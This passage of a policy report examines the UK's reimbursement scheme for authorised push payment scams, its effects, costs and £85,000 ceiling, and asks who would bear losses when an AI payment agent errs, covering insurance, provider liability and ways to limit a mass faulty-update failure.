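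| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses repaid | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses to scams that sent money abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses to scams that used crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

Firms had returned £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88 percent of the money in eligible claims, according to the regulator (PSR, 2026). Frontier's lower figure of 65 percent also counts many losses that the scheme excludes. Both figures are accurate, but Frontier's better describes a victim's chances of repayment before eligibility is decided. Those chances also depend on the bank, since the share repaid ranged from 21 percent at one firm to 94 percent at another.

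Firms introduced new controls. One that had not followed the voluntary code told Frontier that the prospect of paying victims led its chief executive to order a review. It added machine-learning checks, closer monitoring of incoming money and a way to hold risky payments. Its losses were about half of what it had forecast. This fits the prediction by supporters of reimbursement that firms will choose effective controls themselves if they have to pay victims.

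These controls have delayed some customers' payments. Frontier found more friction for riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges, but no sign that people were using Faster Payments less. It had no count of legitimate payments that firms delayed or refused. Separate legislation lets firms hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and need time to contact the customer, according to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026).

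### How much of the fall the scheme caused

Losses were already falling before the scheme began in October 2024. In the first half of that year, losses were 18 percent lower and cases 13 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026). In the scheme's first nine months, claims were about 15 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the FCA and PSR's *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. The two counts differ somewhat, but they don't suggest that the decline sped up much when the scheme began.

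The PSR reported that the share of lost money victims got back under the voluntary arrangements also rose, from 61 percent in 2022 to 67 percent in 2023.

Firms may have acted early because they knew the duty was coming, in which case the scheme caused some of the fall in 2024. Frontier could not measure this effect directly, because the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Its best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most, and some of those didn't cut it at all.

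That pattern fits the incentive, because the firms with the most to lose improved most. Some of it would probably have appeared anyway, since a firm with an unusually bad nine months tends to look better in the next period. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several firms said in interviews that the scheme had led them to spend money. The scheme therefore seems to have reduced fraud, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

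Some of the fraud also moved to payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover and where losses nearly tripled. Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, but also prevented another £18 million of scams that victims had not yet reported, the net benefit falls to between −£4 million and £8 million. Frontier didn't include the cost of delayed payments, which the regulator had estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year before the scheme began. Subtracting that would give between −£29 million and £2 million.

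These totals exclude victims' distress and are calculated as if fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, though it might well have grown. The scheme is therefore much easier to justify as compensation for victims than as a way to save society money overall.

### Careless customers and false claims

Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims because the customer had been too careless, and the share has recently fallen to 2 percent. Confirmed false claims, in which a customer pretended to be a victim, made up 0.5 percent of claims by value.

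These figures are more reassuring about the UK than about AI agents. Only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the scheme existed, and a guarantee can't make people careless if they don't know about it. A company that covers its agent's mistakes would probably advertise that, as American Express did. Firms also told Frontier that the negligence exception was hard to use, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove.

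### What the ceiling leaves uncovered

In 2022, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) proposed a reimbursement scheme with no ceiling on claims. It settled on a ceiling of £415,000 in December 2023, then cut it to £85,000 less than two weeks before the scheme began. The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) explains that payment firms, especially small ones, had warned that very large claims could make them insolvent and deter investors. Of the 147 respondents to its consultation, 120 wanted to keep the higher ceiling, though 100 of the 147 were individual consumers.

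The table shows how much a victim would bear under each ceiling, ignoring the excess.

| Amount stolen | Victim bears with a £415,000 ceiling | Victim bears with an £85,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £100,000 | £0 | £15,000 |
| £300,000 | £0 | £215,000 |
| £500,000 | £85,000 | £415,000 |

The regulator expected the lower ceiling to cover 99.8 percent of cases in full but only about 90 percent of the money. In the one case in 500 above the ceiling, the uncovered amount would average about 50 times the average loss across all cases. In Frontier's later figures, less than 1 percent of eligible claims and less than 5 percent of the money were above the ceiling. Those figures probably understate the problem, because investment scams tend to be large and victims can take 18 months to report them.

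Frontier concludes that the ceiling hasn't meaningfully reduced consumers' protection. That is true of consumers as a group, but the few victims whose losses exceed the ceiling are the most likely to lose their savings. Firms that had followed the voluntary code chose to repay an average of 37 percent of the amounts above the ceiling, although some repaid nearly all and others nothing. Victims can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

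A scheme meant to prevent ruin would leave customers to bear more of the small losses and less of the large ones. Firms might be able to afford this. They had about 301,500 eligible claims in the first 18 months, so another £100 of excess on each would have saved them up to £30 million. The amounts above the ceiling came to less than £18 million, or 5 percent of roughly £359 million. The real saving would be smaller, because many claims are for less than £200 and vulnerable customers pay no excess, but the two sums are similar. A higher excess would be hard on poorer victims, though, and it wouldn't help a small firm that suddenly owed one customer £2 million.

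The £85,000 reimbursement ceiling matched the UK's guarantee for bank deposits until December 2025, when the guarantee rose to £120,000 and the ceiling stayed the same. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision by May 2027, but does not list the ceiling or AI agents among its topics.

### Whether an agent's mistake would count

Suppose an agent pays an honest builder £100,000 instead of £1,000, and nobody was tricked. The scheme doesn't apply, because the law behind it covers only payments that follow "fraud or dishonesty."

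If a criminal hijacks the agent, that is fraud, but the scheme covers the payment only if the customer also authorised it. The regulator's guidance covers two similar cases. If a customer hands control of an account to a fraudster, payments the fraudster makes are outside the scheme, although they may count as unauthorised under other rules. If an accountant or lawyer carries out a payment that turns out to be a scam, the scheme may apply, but only if the customer personally authorised the payment.

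By analogy, a customer who approves a £100,000 payment drafted by a hijacked agent could recover £85,000 and lose £15,000. If the agent sends the money without asking, the customer probably can't use the scheme. They could argue that the payment was unauthorised, in which case UK law would generally require the bank to refund all but £35, with no upper limit. But the bank could reply that the customer had authorised whatever the agent did, and the customer might then lose the full £100,000.

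UK lawyers and officials haven't settled which answer is right. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said a principal is typically responsible for an agent that stays within its remit. But Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a broad permission and still do something its user never expected, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. The government has asked in its consultation whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents.

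Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that regulators might use the fraud scheme as a model. The duty to repay could carry over fairly easily if it applied to any payment outside the customer's recorded instructions. The equal split would not carry over as easily, because a firm that holds a criminal's account can look for signs of crime, while the builder's bank had no reason to suspect an honest builder.

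Other places make repayment depend more on fault. Singapore's framework, in effect since December 2024, covers phishing, in which criminals use a fake website or message to steal a customer's login details. The bank pays if it neglected specific duties, such as sending alerts. If only the phone company neglected its duties, it pays, and if neither did, the customer bears the loss. Australia's 2025 law puts duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms, and customers can seek compensation from those that fail to meet them. Under the EU's new payment rules, provisionally agreed in November 2025, a payment firm must refund a customer who was tricked by someone impersonating that firm, if the customer reports it to the police. The firm must also cover losses when it lacks proper fraud controls, and an online platform that ignored warnings about fraudulent content may have to repay the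 firm. An agent's honest mistake doesn't fit any of these schemes well, although the Australian and EU idea of making technology companies pay could be useful where the agent's provider is at fault.

### One faulty update and a $200 million bill

The UK scheme handles a steady flow of separate frauds, but a fault in an agent could harm all of its victims at once. If a company's agent pays bills for 200,000 people, and a faulty update one night makes it pay everyone's $1,000 rent a second time, the extra payments total $200 million.

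The £85,000 ceiling on each claim doesn't help, because every claim is far below it. Like a cap on each payment, it doesn't limit the total. A $100 excess would reduce the bill only to $180 million.

The number of claims would also be a problem. Customers across the UK made about 86,500 claims under the scheme in the first quarter of 2026. This one fault would produce more than twice as many overnight, and a five-day deadline would leave little time to check them.

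Most of the landlords are honest and could return the money, so the final loss might be much smaller than $200 million. But recovering it would mean contacting up to 200,000 people, some of whom would have spent it. If a hijacker had sent the money to criminals, much less would come back. UK firms have recovered only 16 percent of the money in eligible scam claims.

Whether the customers' banks could pay depends on their size. JPMorgan earns more than $50 billion a year, so it could cover the entire bill with about a day and a half of profit. A small payment firm with $50 million of capital would lose all of it if it held a quarter of the affected accounts. Even ordinary claims in the UK have strained some firms. Frontier found one whose yearly repayments rose by an amount equal to 2.6 percent of its revenue.

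The agent's provider is the obvious company to hold responsible, because its update caused the loss. If it has $30 million, it can pay each customer $150. It may owe even less under its contract, because software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over the past year. At $10 a month, that is $120 per customer, or $24 million in all. If the fault lay in a model from a larger AI company, that company might have enough money to repay everyone, but its contract would be with the provider and would probably contain a similar limit.

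Ordinary software has already failed in a similar way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. Unlike these large businesses with lawyers, a household that lost $1,000 would have little reason to sue alone.

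### What insurance would cost and cover

Suppose each of the 200,000 customers has a one-in-50 chance each year of losing $1,000 to a fault. If the faults were independent, claims would average $4 million a year, and an insurer with $4.2 million could pay them all in almost any year.

If one shared fault hit every customer at once, the average loss would still be $4 million a year, or $20 per customer. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $200 million in the year the fault occurred, so it would need access to $200 million from the first day. If investors wanted 8 percent a year to keep that money available, this would add $16 million a year, or $80 per customer, to the $20. A large reinsurer, which insures other insurers, could probably provide the money for less, because the same capital could also cover risks unrelated to software, such as hurricanes.

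A provider's liability insurance doesn't guarantee that customers get paid, because it pays only what the provider legally owes. If the provider's terms validly make customers responsible for what the agent does, neither the provider nor its insurer owes them anything.

Several common insurance policies would probably not cover the double rent payments. Crime insurance mainly covers theft, and nobody stole this money. General liability insurance covers injuries and physical damage, not money sent to the wrong place. The policy most likely to pay is errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a company's service failed and cost its customers money.

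Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI, which would apply to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions.

Others sell insurance made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for claims over AI that performs worse than expected. A policy that compares accuracy with an agreed baseline works better for a gradual decline than for a rare disaster. If an agent makes 100 million payments a year, 200,000 wrong ones lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which might not be enough to trigger a payout.

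Insurers' main worry is a fault that many companies share. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, similarly warns that a failure in a widely used model could spread rapidly through firms and markets. If ten providers had built their agents on the same faulty model, the $200 million bill could become $2 billion, and covering all ten would not have spread an insurer's risk.

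Mills also found that about 26 percent of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, but few realize that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. Many customers may therefore assume that a loss like this is already covered.

### Why a provider that can't pay takes too little care

A company can't lose more than it has, so it has less reason to prevent a larger loss, as Shavell's model predicts. Suppose the provider could test every update much more thoroughly for $2 million a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of the $200 million failure from one in 50 to one in 200. The tests would prevent an average of $3 million in losses a year, more than they cost. But the provider has only $30 million to lose, so the tests are worth only $450,000 a year to its owners, who would save money by skipping them.

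Requiring banks to repay customers first would protect the customers but wouldn't fix the provider's incentive. Freshfields recommends that payment firms share the risk with agent developers by contract. This is sensible, but a developer with $30 million could pay at most that much, leaving the banks to cover the other $170 million.

Requiring the provider to carry $200 million of insurance could restore the incentive. If the premium equaled expected claims, the tests would cut it from $4 million to $1 million, leaving the provider $1 million a year better off after paying for the tests. This works only if the insurer can check that the tests happen and judge how much they help, which is difficult for a failure that has never occurred. The requirement could also keep small companies out of the market, because the capital behind the policy costs far more than the expected claims.

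It may be easier to limit the losses. If each customer's bank refused to let the agent spend more than $300 beyond the customer's usual bills, the update could cost at most $60 million. The provider could also install each update for 1 percent of its customers and wait a few days before giving it to the rest. If somebody noticed the double payments in that time, 2,000 people would have lost $1,000 each, and the provider could repay the $2 million from its own money.
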